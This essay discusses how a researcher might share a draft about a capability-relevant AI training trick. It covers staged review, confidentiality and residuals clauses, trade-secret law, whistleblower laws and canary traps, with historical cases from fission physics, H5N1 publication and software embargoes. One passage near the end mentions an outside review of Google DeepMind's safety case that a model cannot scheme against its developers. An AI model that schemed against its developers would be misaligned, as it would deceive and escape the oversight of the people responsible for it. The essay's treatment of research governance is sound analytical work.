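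The sequence of the stages matters because if the colleague at the company says that developers have tried every ordering worth trying, she may never need to show anyone the rule. But a reassuring answer to a vague question is weak evidence, and she may be tempted to accept it because it lets her publish. Before asking, she should write down which answers would satisfy her and which would mean going on to the next stage.

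### What secrecy costs

Staged review is slow. If a researcher consults three readers one at a time and each takes a week, she needs three weeks, while emailing them all at once might take only one. The delay matters little if nobody else will find the idea for years. But if someone else will find it in three months, nearly a quarter of that time will have passed before she decides whether to publish. Staged review also delays the harmless part of the draft.

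Need-to-know sharing also weakens criticism, and Conjecture's experience suggests how much a group can lose as a result. Leahy and colleagues concluded that most of the company's work so far had not made meaningful progress on alignment. They had spent months on one theoretical account of language models before more experienced researchers told them it did not help. They decided to publish sooner, even if some of the work was stupid, to get outside views. They excluded dangerous ideas from this change, as the policy required. Secret projects therefore did not benefit from earlier publication, although there is no reason to think they contained fewer mistakes than the company's other research.

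People who cannot discuss their work may also become lonely. Most employees at Conjecture were young immigrants whose social life centred on their colleagues, and Conjecture acknowledged in its policy that keeping secrets could be emotionally hard on them. It treated this as a security problem too, because a stressed or isolated person is more likely to reveal a secret. It considered giving employees some open work as well, and a trusted confidant who would know their project only in outline. An author could similarly tell each reader who else has seen the draft, so that the reader has someone to talk to, but this would undo the benefit of splitting the draft.

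Secrecy also causes duplicated effort. Conjecture listed avoiding redundant projects among its reasons for sharing information, yet its coffee-break rule could leave two people working on the same idea without either learning of it from the other. Leahy and colleagues heard from many interpretability researchers that short experiments and unpublished results contained much knowledge that others could use. If five groups each spend a month discovering that the same ordering rule fails in large models, the field loses four months of work. For a capability-relevant idea, some of this waste may be welcome because it slows down people the author does not want to help, but it also slows down safety researchers.

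### MIRI's experience of keeping research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of AI alignment, restricted sharing more than most safety groups. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the usual practice of publishing results unless there is a reason to withhold them.

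MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to aim an AI system at a chosen goal, and it could not predict what else its insights might lead to. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but does not make computers faster, and these would be safe to publish. Others might resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a photograph of a cat by itself but was central to discovering methods that can. Since MIRI could not tell in advance which kind an insight would be, it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. It noted that this worry matters less if advanced AI is close, because new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it.

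The more surprising reason was that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not yet considered. They said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. Under the new policy, they could share a half-formed idea with colleagues and assess its dangers only if someone later wanted to publish it. MIRI also expected to save the time it had spent explaining unfinished work to outsiders, many of whom had misunderstood its papers.

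These are the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI did not describe comparing the work they produced with and without secrecy. If careful readers often misunderstand why a result matters, the explanation or the idea may be at fault, and a group that stops explaining its work will take longer to find out which.

Later events do not settle whether the policy worked. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that research "continued apace" and that MIRI had hired three more researchers since its 2017 fundraiser, but MIRI had announced the policy only in November 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its two most prominent researchers, came to feel that their past alignment research had failed, and in 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and public outreach. Secrecy may have contributed to the failure by keeping useful critics away, but the problem was extremely hard, and open research might have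 failed too. Outsiders can't easily judge because much of the work is still private.

MIRI's researchers could at least criticise one another's ideas privately. The researcher with the training trick works on her draft without such a group, so MIRI's policy would have most of the same drawbacks for her but few of the benefits.

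## What confidentiality agreements can and cannot do

Staged review limits what each reader learns, but at least one reader may still have to see the ordering rule. The researcher can first ask that reader to sign a confidentiality agreement, a contract that restricts what he may disclose or use. It mainly prevents misunderstandings. For example, a professor who has agreed in writing not to show the draft to his students can't assume they were allowed to see it. The agreement does much less to stop a reader who decides to break it, and it can do almost nothing once the idea has leaked.

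A confidentiality agreement binds only the people who sign it. If a colleague at an AI company signs in his own name, his employer isn't bound, and he probably has no authority to sign on its behalf.

### An agreement for one draft, clause by clause

The agreement must first define what is confidential. "Everything we discuss" is too broad, because it could cover things the reviewer already knew, and he may not take it seriously. Describing the secret precisely would put it into the contract. The researcher can instead refer to "the nine-page draft of 3 March" and add a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file that identifies the exact version without revealing its contents. She should also specify whether the draft's existence is confidential. Many commercial agreements protect spoken remarks only if the speaker confirms them in writing soon afterwards. She should delete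 any such condition, because it would make her write down what she had chosen to say aloud.

The agreement needs a clause on permitted use because a reviewer could keep a technique secret and still apply it in his own work. The clause can limit him to advising the author on whether to release the draft and running only the experiments she requests. It can't realistically stop the draft from influencing his plans.

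If she starts from a commercial template, the clause on onward sharing needs the most care. Such templates usually let the recipient pass information to employees and advisers who need it, which is sensible when two companies are negotiating. But the same clause could allow the colleague at the AI company to share the draft with co-workers, which is the leak she fears. Her version should forbid sharing with anyone, including students, co-authors and managers, unless she agrees in writing.

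The agreement needs a separate clause on AI tools, because a reader may not think of pasting text into a chatbot as showing it to someone. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026) cites surveys in which roughly four in ten employees admitted entering sensitive workplace information into AI tools without permission. It also warns that banning only the use of the text for training is too narrow, since an assistant can keep the text in its memory, its logs or a connected program. The researcher could prohibit all hosted models and automatic meeting notes, but allow a model that runs offline on the reader's own computer. He would also have to check whether his own email program summarises attachments.

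A deletion clause might give the reviewer two weeks after sending comments to erase all copies of the draft and confirm the deletion. Most people can't remove a single file from their employer's backups, so an honest agreement makes an exception for backups but forbids the reviewer from restoring the draft from them. The clause has no effect on what the reviewer remembers.

A confidentiality agreement should last roughly as long as the idea stays sensitive. Two years might suit a training trick, and a reviewer is more likely to accept that than a lifetime term. Some American courts have treated the end of a confidentiality agreement as the end of trade-secret protection for what it covered, so the researcher should choose an end date after which she would no longer mind the reviewer discussing the idea.

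### The usual exceptions

Nearly all confidentiality agreements exempt information that is already public or later becomes public through no fault of the recipient. If another group publishes the ordering rule, the reader may discuss it. He should still not mention that the researcher found it too, since others could infer from a second, independent discovery that the rule probably works.

Another exception covers what the reader already knew, which is fair but easy to claim falsely afterwards. Before he opens the draft, he could write a dated note of what he knows about data ordering and keep it sealed. If a dispute arises, the note protects both him and the sender by showing what he knew beforehand. The colleague at the AI company may be unable to write such a note without recording his employer's secrets.

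The exception for independent discovery lets a reviewer use an idea that they or their organisation develop without the draft. This is easy to apply to a colleague who never saw the draft, but nearly impossible to apply to the reviewer, who can't be sure they would have thought of the idea anyway.

The last common exception is for disclosure that the law compels, such as a reply to a court order. The agreement can require the reviewer to warn the author first, if the law allows, and to disclose no more than he must. A reviewer at an American state university may also be subject to a public-records law, under which journalists or companies can request his emails. Many of these laws exempt unpublished research, but the author should check whether the relevant one does before emailing him anything.

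### Why a residuals clause defeats the purpose

Some agreements, especially those drafted by large technology companies, contain a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use any information that stays in the unaided memory of people who saw the confidential material. Companies reasonably argue that an engineer who reads a partner's documents can't later separate what she learned there from everything else she knows, and that her employer doesn't want a lawsuit over every design she works on.

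A residuals clause, which lets recipients use what they remember, does limited damage when the secret is a long piece of code, because nobody remembers tens of thousands of lines. But a reviewer will remember the researcher's three sentences whether he tries to or not. Some versions exclude information memorised on purpose, but that doesn't help her, since he needs no effort to remember it. Her agreement would then protect the file but let his employer use the idea. Some residuals clauses permit use but not disclosure, which would still let a company apply the idea to its next model.

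She should therefore read any agreement that a reviewer's employer supplies and also look for a "feedback" clause, which may give the employer rights over suggestions exchanged during the review. If the employer won't remove the residuals clause, she should not show that reviewer the rule.

### What trade-secret law adds

The law may protect a secret even where a contract does not. The main American statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016. *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk* (Vinti and Choy, 2026) explains that information qualifies under the DTSA if it has economic value because it is not generally known or easy to find out, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner can take legal action against someone who acquires it by improper means, or who uses or discloses it in breach of a duty.

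A method that saves a fifth of the computing power probably has the necessary value, even if the researcher never wants to sell it. Whether she has taken reasonable measures depends on how she circulates the draft. Emailing it to four friends without conditions could forfeit protection. A signed agreement, a short access list and a ban on hosted AI tools would support her claim. Vinti and Choy add that a trade secret, unlike a patent, is not presumed valid, so its owner has to prove that it qualifies. The researcher may not own the secret if her university has a right to her inventions. The DTSA also requires the secret to be connected to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, and a defendant could dispute that connection for a method she has tried only on three small university models.

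Even if the trick is a valid trade secret, anyone may use it if they discover it independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. Nor can the owner claim a person's general skill and experience. A reader who comes away from the draft with better judgement about how to design training runs may take that judgement to his next job, but not the ordering rule. It is hard to say whether "data order matters more than people think" counts as general knowledge or as part of the secret, and this is the hint that would help a competitor most.

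### What a lawsuit can recover

Courts can award large sums when someone misuses secrets received for evaluation. Vinti and Choy describe a California case in which the oil company Phillips 66 examined the secrets of Propel Fuels, a fuel retailer, while considering whether to buy it. A jury found that Phillips 66 had misappropriated them and awarded Propel $604.9 million in October 2024. In July 2025 the judge added $195 million as punishment, for a total of about $800 million. The risk of having to pay such a sum gives a business good reason to keep a promise of confidentiality.

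The researcher might also, in theory, have a sizeable claim. A court can order a company to hand over what it gained unjustly. Bloomberg Government quotes an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and a fifth of that is nearly $16 million. But the money would go to her or her university, while the harm she feared, faster progress towards dangerous systems, would affect everyone. The company would also still know how to train models more cheaply.

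An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is more useful if it comes before the draft is released. If a reader announced that he would post the draft, a judge might stop him beforehand. Once he had posted it, the judge could order him to take it down but could not recall the copies. In a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, which Bloomberg Government also discusses, the court treated the absorption of Waymo's designs into Uber's engineering as irreparable harm, because nobody could reliably separate the designs' influence from the rest of the work. American regulators made a company called Everalbum delete models it had trained on improperly obtained biometric data. A court could in principle order the same for a model trained with a stolen method, but the researcher would first have to prove that the company used the method.

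If a researcher sued a company for using her confidential rule for ordering training data, the hardest part would be proving that the company used it, because the order of the data leaves no visible trace in the finished model. She would need the company's internal records, and a judge may dismiss her case before she can demand them, as happened when xAI sued OpenAI. If the company claimed that its staff had found the rule independently, she would have to show otherwise. She would also have to describe the rule to the court and the company's lawyers. Sealed filings and protective orders limit who sees it, but more people would still learn the rule, and anyone who heard about a public lawsuit could infer that it is valuable.

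An American trade-secret case can cost each side hundreds of thousands of dollars before trial and more than a million by the end. Few researchers have that much, and a lawyer working for a share of the winnings will want more evidence than a suspicion. The university could afford to sue, but its lawyers may see little reason to spend the money protecting a method it never planned to sell. Everyone involved can foresee this, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit.

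### Which reports the law protects

A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement may later decide he should warn someone. American law offers him two possible protections, and a bill that is not yet law could add a third.

| Protection | Status | Who may report | To whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity in the DTSA | In force since 2016 | Any individual | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law |
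| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees of leading AI developers who deal with critical safety risks | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | Catastrophic danger from the developer's activities, or breaches of the act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in November 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and supervisors | Security lapses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to serious danger |

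The DTSA immunity protects unpaid reviewers as well as employees from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. Its main limitation is that the person must be reporting a suspected violation of law. Finding a cheaper way to train a model is legal, so a reviewer who disclosed the researcher's method to an official only because it worried him would have no immunity.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers of the most computationally demanding models from using a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger need not be illegal, but it must come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower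 Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), employees must also have an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. CalMatters specifies that this duty falls on large developers.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with recognising that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The final act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who notices the same danger may have no claim under it. SB 53 would not help the researcher's university and nonprofit colleagues. The colleague at the AI company could rely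 on it only if it covered his job and he were reporting his own employer, for instance for using her trick recklessly.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, sponsored by Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties, would forbid employers to retaliate against people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the failure broke no law. Workers who won their case could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays for work, so it would not cover a friend who reads a draft for free. It also would not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

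The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on November 5. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. They would then be dealing with different leaders, since Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

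### OpenAI's exit agreements and the case for a narrow contract

Critics of secrecy contracts say these contracts can silence the people who know most about a danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, said the company asked him to sign exit papers with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise it. He understood that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million and describes the promise as lifelong. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and he kept the equity.

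OpenAI then wrote to former employees, releasing some from the clause and telling others that it did "not intend to enforce" their agreements. Jeremy Schlatter, one of those released, noticed that he could now criticise the company but had also promised not to reveal that the clause existed, so he said nothing about his release until OpenAI gave him permission. He thought he might have been unusually cautious, but other careful people may also stay silent about things their contracts allow them to say.

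Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, considered ordinary confidentiality agreements a bigger obstacle than the non-disparagement clause. She pointed out that these agreements already prohibit any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar complaint in an open letter. They asked companies not to punish staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied that such disclosures could be dangerous, and that the letter would let safety staff make them at will.

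The researcher can meet most of the objection by keeping her agreement narrow. It would cover one draft for two years, and a reader who refused to sign would lose only the chance to read it. It should let a reader who signs criticise her, say publicly that he has signed, and tell a lawyer or a responsible government official about a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law. Listing the permitted recipients addresses Achiam's worry better than a general right to speak out. Since no American official has clear responsibility for dangerous training methods, the researcher and reader could also name someone they both trust, whom either may consult about a disagreement.

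Under this arrangement, a reviewer still cannot warn the public if the official and the trusted person both do nothing. That seems acceptable for a draft about a training trick, because describing the danger in any detail would spread it. It would be harder to defend for a draft about a fault in a system people already use, because the public may need the warning to protect themselves.

### Promises without a contract

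Many researchers would rather give their word than sign an agreement, and signing may require weeks of discussion with an employer's lawyers. An unwritten promise relies mainly on reputation. Barnes recalled that financial penalties never influenced her decisions about OpenAI, but that she wanted to be known for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

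A contract might add little to the deterrent that a reader's reputation already provides. To take invented figures, suppose that a reader values his reputation at $300,000 and has a 5 percent chance of being caught if he misuses a technique from the draft. His expected loss is $15,000. If he has also signed a contract, and there is a 2 percent chance that the researcher would sue and win $1 million once he is caught, his expected loss rises by only $1,000. Doubling the chance of detection would double the total, from $16,000 to $32,000. This reasoning applies only to deliberate misuse, since a careless reader doesn't weigh the expected loss. Reputation also matters less to someone who is about to leave the field.

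A promise of confidentiality is hardest to keep when reviewers believe the idea is harmless. They may think the author is mistaken and feel free to write a blog post about it. Some alignment researchers argue that they should stay silent anyway, because researchers disagree widely about which ideas are dangerous, nearly all of them think their own view is right, and nobody can yet show who is correct. If reviewers acted on their own views, a secret would last only until it reached someone who thought it harmless, and authors would soon stop asking for advice.

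The duty of confidentiality is usually limited to what a reader learned solely from the person who asked for it. Without that limit, anyone could stop others from discussing common knowledge by telling them it was secret. One version adds a time limit, so that a reader who would have found the idea himself in a week has to keep quiet only for that week. He is a poor judge of that date, though, because most good ideas look obvious afterwards. The duty also doesn't cover the worries of third parties. If Alice is happy for him to discuss her work, he need not stay silent because Bob finds it alarming.

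The argument that a reviewer must keep an idea secret is persuasive if the reviewer agreed to do so before hearing it. It is weaker if the researcher explains the idea first and asks for secrecy afterwards, because the reviewer had no chance to refuse.

### Marked copies and canary traps

Contracts and reputation both depend on identifying the leaker, and an author can make that more likely by giving each reviewer a slightly different copy. The simplest method is to print the reviewer's name across every page, which also reminds them not to forward the draft. A canary trap uses hidden differences instead, so that a leaked passage reveals whose copy it came from. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once sent staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences, in a pattern that identified a leaker.

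To tell four readers' copies apart, the researcher needs only three phrases that she can word in two ways, A and B. She gives each reader a copy with a different pattern: AAA, ABB, BAB or BBA. Any two of the phrases are enough to identify the copy, so she can still trace a leaked passage that leaves one out. She should vary only unimportant wording, because changing the results would mean her reviewers were judging different papers.

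Giving each reader a slightly different copy can show whose copy leaked, but not always who leaked it. An intruder may have taken it from the reader's mailbox, or a student may have found it on a shared computer, so the sender should ask the reader what happened before accusing him. Two readers can find the differences by comparing their copies, and a chatbot that rewrites the draft will accidentally remove most of them.

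The bigger weakness for the ordering rule is that a reader can leak it without copying any of the draft's wording. He can explain it in conversation in three sentences of his own, and every version of the draft would have taught him the same thing.

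## How dangerous manuscripts were circulated in other fields

When an idea is this easy to pass on, the risk of a leak depends heavily on who reads the draft. Physicists, virologists and security researchers have had to choose readers for results much more dangerous than a training technique. Some physicists relied on friends, some virologists relied on an official board, and some security researchers told only the people who could fix the problem.

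### Szilard's request for silence

In January 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on February 2. As Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission did release these neutrons.

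*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, reconstructs from letters and interviews how Szilard guessed that Joliot was working on fission. A secretary at Columbia University had opened a colleague's telegram by mistake, and it said that Joliot's experiments were secret. Nobody knows which experiments the sender meant, but Szilard's guess was correct, so a request for secrecy had helped an outsider identify the research.

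By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a detailed plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but ask the editors to delay printing them. They would send copies only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed. Enrico Fermi, who had answered Szilard's first suggestion with "Nuts!", delayed his own paper because most of his colleagues wanted him to.

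The French refused. Szilard's February letter had said that a cable might follow, and when none came for weeks, they assumed he had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. When the proposal finally arrived, it seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Niels Bohr. The French also doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing credit and funding to those who didn't. A press release about the Washington group's work made them think the secret was already out. They also didn't believe that manuscripts passing between four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union.

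On April 22, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. One group had undone the restraint of all the others, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. But bad timing and a little-known messenger also contributed, and Szilard could have avoided both.

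### Breit's committee and what its silence revealed

Over the next year, individual physicists withheld some papers on their own. In the spring of 1940, George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and turned to a much scarcer material. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. French and British scientists also lacked the figure and neglected carbon, so the secrecy misled people Fermi would have wanted to help.

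Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper in which Turner had, without realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. On June 15, the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that route but hadn't seen any connection with fission. Anyone who had read Turner's paper could have warned them, but only a few people had.

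Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his position on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers related to fission before printing them. Weart dates Breit's letters to around the beginning of June, while Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, writes that Breit proposed the committee in April. Physicists already working in the field reviewed the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones, and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

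Weart describes no leak by the committee's readers, but the sudden lack of papers was itself informative. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make. He found none, and noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the subject.

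Overall, the committee seems to have improved decisions, because it could recognise dangers that authors like the Berkeley physicists had missed. It would have helped less if the researchers could have published without an editor.

### Two bird flu papers and a board that changed its mind

In 2011, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. According to the Biological Weapons Convention's *Avian Flu* (2012), he reportedly declined to say exactly which mutations were responsible. People therefore knew that the virus could be made to spread this way before any official board advised on publication.

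The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both manuscripts. This standing board has up to 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing (*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*). Its members had security clearances, but the board could only give advice. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that all 23 members who voted wanted the journals to remove key details and share them only with researchers who needed them. The journals agreed, although *Science* insisted that the government first produce a written plan for giving the details to those researchers.

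In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group recommended full publication after a delay. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) names two dissenters: Paul Keim, who chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), and Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The US government then asked the NSABB to consider revised manuscripts.

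The board met again on March 29 and 30. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further corrections (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority thought neither paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the results might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority believed that Fouchier's viruses seemed to have both properties, and that existing surveillance could not soon make much use of the data.

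*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

It is hard to say whether the second review led to a better decision. The board's members knew more than they had in the autumn, because the authors had clarified their results and the board had seen new evidence from outside the laboratory. But Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the organisers had filled the meeting with flu researchers who had an interest in publication and had not invited the disinterested experts he recommended. He also called the classified security briefing "useless". Maher reports these complaints in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, drawing on a confidential letter from the board's internal correspondence that someone leaked to *Nature*.

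The 23 judgements in the first vote were not independent either. All the members had read the same manuscripts, and most changed their minds after hearing the same clarifications. In the averaging model described earlier, their errors would be highly correlated, and a board half the size might have done about as well.

### Why the need-to-know plan failed

By the second meeting, officials had concluded that sharing the details selectively was too difficult. Maher explains that board members therefore had to choose between full publication and none, without the compromise they had all supported in the autumn. Some members may have voted to publish because they opposed suppressing the papers altogether.

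The people who needed the details worked in many countries, including those where the virus was circulating. Someone would have had to vet them, send them the material and decide what they could do with it. Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to do this and that no agency was willing to take it on. The WHO group also concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly because national and international law was too complex. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* describes one legal obstacle, which is that American export controls exempt openly published research but can require a licence for sharing unpublished details with foreigners, even in conversation. Removing the details from the papers would therefore have kept them from the American government's own partners in public health.

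The plan also came too late, because the manuscripts the board was trying to restrict had been circulating for months. In *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, Butler quotes the biodefence expert Richard Ebright's point that many flu researchers had already seen them. The board said afterwards that a secure way of sharing such material was still essential, and that funders and researchers should identify dangerous projects long before anyone writes a paper.

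### Software flaws and early warnings

Security researchers who find a flaw in widely used software usually tell its maker privately and agree on a date for publication. The delay, called an embargo, gives engineers time to write a fix. The researchers share the flaw with people who can repair it, and don't ask them to advise on whether to publish.

In June 2017, Google's researchers told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws now known as Spectre and Meltdown. The companies planned to announce them on January 9, 2018. More and more engineers had to learn about the flaws to prepare fixes, and some of the work was public because anyone can read changes to the Linux operating system. Outsiders noticed the unusual activity and began to guess the reason. A news site published a story on January 2, and Google and others released the details the next day, six days early.

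The embargo had lasted seven months, and there is no sign that any reader deliberately broke it. Like Flerov, the outsiders inferred a secret from the behaviour of people who knew it. The choice of readers also caused complaints, because Intel had told some of its customers but not the US government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws from the public announcements.

Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given a standing group of security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers as soon as a fix is ready. In March 2012, attack code for one flaw appeared on a Chinese website within days of the fix. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data from his private report in the code. That May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Auriemma's data had acted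 as an accidental canary trap, exposing the leak only after the code was public.

The programme came under suspicion again in July 2025, when attackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software about a day before the fix came out. Microsoft had already warned its partners, and it investigated whether one of them had leaked the details. It didn't publicly confirm a leak that summer, and the attackers may have found the flaws another way, since a researcher had demonstrated an attack at a contest in May. Microsoft nevertheless stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. A confidentiality agreement gives little protection against such a requirement. Those companies would instead get a general description when the fix came out.

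### How Microsoft handled a gap in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In 2023, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could disguise the sequences of known toxins so that this software often missed them. They treated the finding like a software flaw, privately warning the companies and helping them improve their checks before publishing details of the problem.

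*Science* published the study in October 2025. The improved software still missed about 3 percent of the designs that the team thought most likely to work. The paper describes how serious the problem was and how well the fixes performed, but a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the sensitive data and code. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Anyone who wants access has to say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and may have to sign a confidentiality agreement for the tier they request.

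IBBIS was willing to do the work that no agency would take on in 2012, and Microsoft funded it to continue. Its task was also easier than sharing the flu data, because the Microsoft team could explain the problem without publishing the sequences and could identify the companies that needed to act. No leak was discovered before publication. The early readers clearly reduced the potential harm from publication, since most of the gap had been closed by then. It is less clear how well IBBIS can judge a stranger's intentions from an application.

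### The July 2026 proposal for alignment research

No comparable system exists for most AI research, but Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes one in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). He worries that researchers could call evidence an information hazard just to avoid showing it to critics. Under his proposal, a committee would have to approve every decision to withhold material from an alignment study. It would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who took no part in the study, and an outside expert.

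A company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert when the work involves commercial secrets, but it would still have to name an external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For claims used to justify releasing a system, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve experiments on people.

The committee would have to describe who could misuse the material, how much harm they could plausibly do, and whether a milder measure would work. It would also have to choose a level of disclosure, from full publication to delayed release, and say when it would reconsider. It could not approve the restriction without all of this. A public log would show what kind of material the committee had withheld, until when, and which members had signed. Anyone could appeal to a new committee, at least half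 of whose members would be new to the case.

There is some evidence that alignment research needs more outside scrutiny. Navaie examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim, although this was a pilot sample that he chose himself and coded alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme against its developers. The reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to failings specific to the company.

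The proposal is less suited to preventing leaks. It applies when a researcher wants to withhold something, so an author who wrongly thinks her draft is harmless would never submit it to the committee. The researcher's trick might not qualify anyway, because it is a discovery about efficiency, not a claim about safety. Navaie's procedure also gives little detail on how committee members should receive and store the material, or whether they may work for a competitor.

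The log and the right of appeal also create risks. From an entry recording that a committee had withheld a training method, readers could get a hint of the researcher's discovery and learn the names of people who know it. An appeal would bring in at least two new readers, so at least five people would know the method, including the researcher. Committees could reduce the risk from the log by publishing their entries together once a year under broad headings, but the public would then wait longer to challenge a decision.

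Navaie acknowledges that the procedure would take time and money, and that a company adopting it alone could fall behind its rivals. He suggests that conferences, funders or regulators should require it. Nobody has tested the committee in practice. He calls the wider code a well-specified proposal, "not a validated intervention".

### A standing committee or new readers for each draft

The two fission papers of 1940 are the best argument for a standing committee. Neither Turner nor the Berkeley physicists understood how their results fitted together, and a reader who saw only one of the papers might not have either. AI researchers could miss similar connections. Suppose one draft describes a way to order training data, and another a way to measure how useful each piece of data is using little computing power. Each may look minor, but together they could save much more computing power than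 either would alone. Reviewers chosen separately for each draft would see only one of them, so they could not notice the connection.

A standing committee can also prepare in advance. Holtcamp describes a survey by David Resnik and colleagues, which found that only 7.7 percent of 155 life-science journals had a written policy for research that could be misused. One editor had handled such papers but had never heard the term "dual use". An author who chooses new readers each time is similarly unprepared, because she has to negotiate confidentiality, check employers and explain the danger from the beginning. A respected committee might also persuade a rival group to wait, which Szilard could not do alone.

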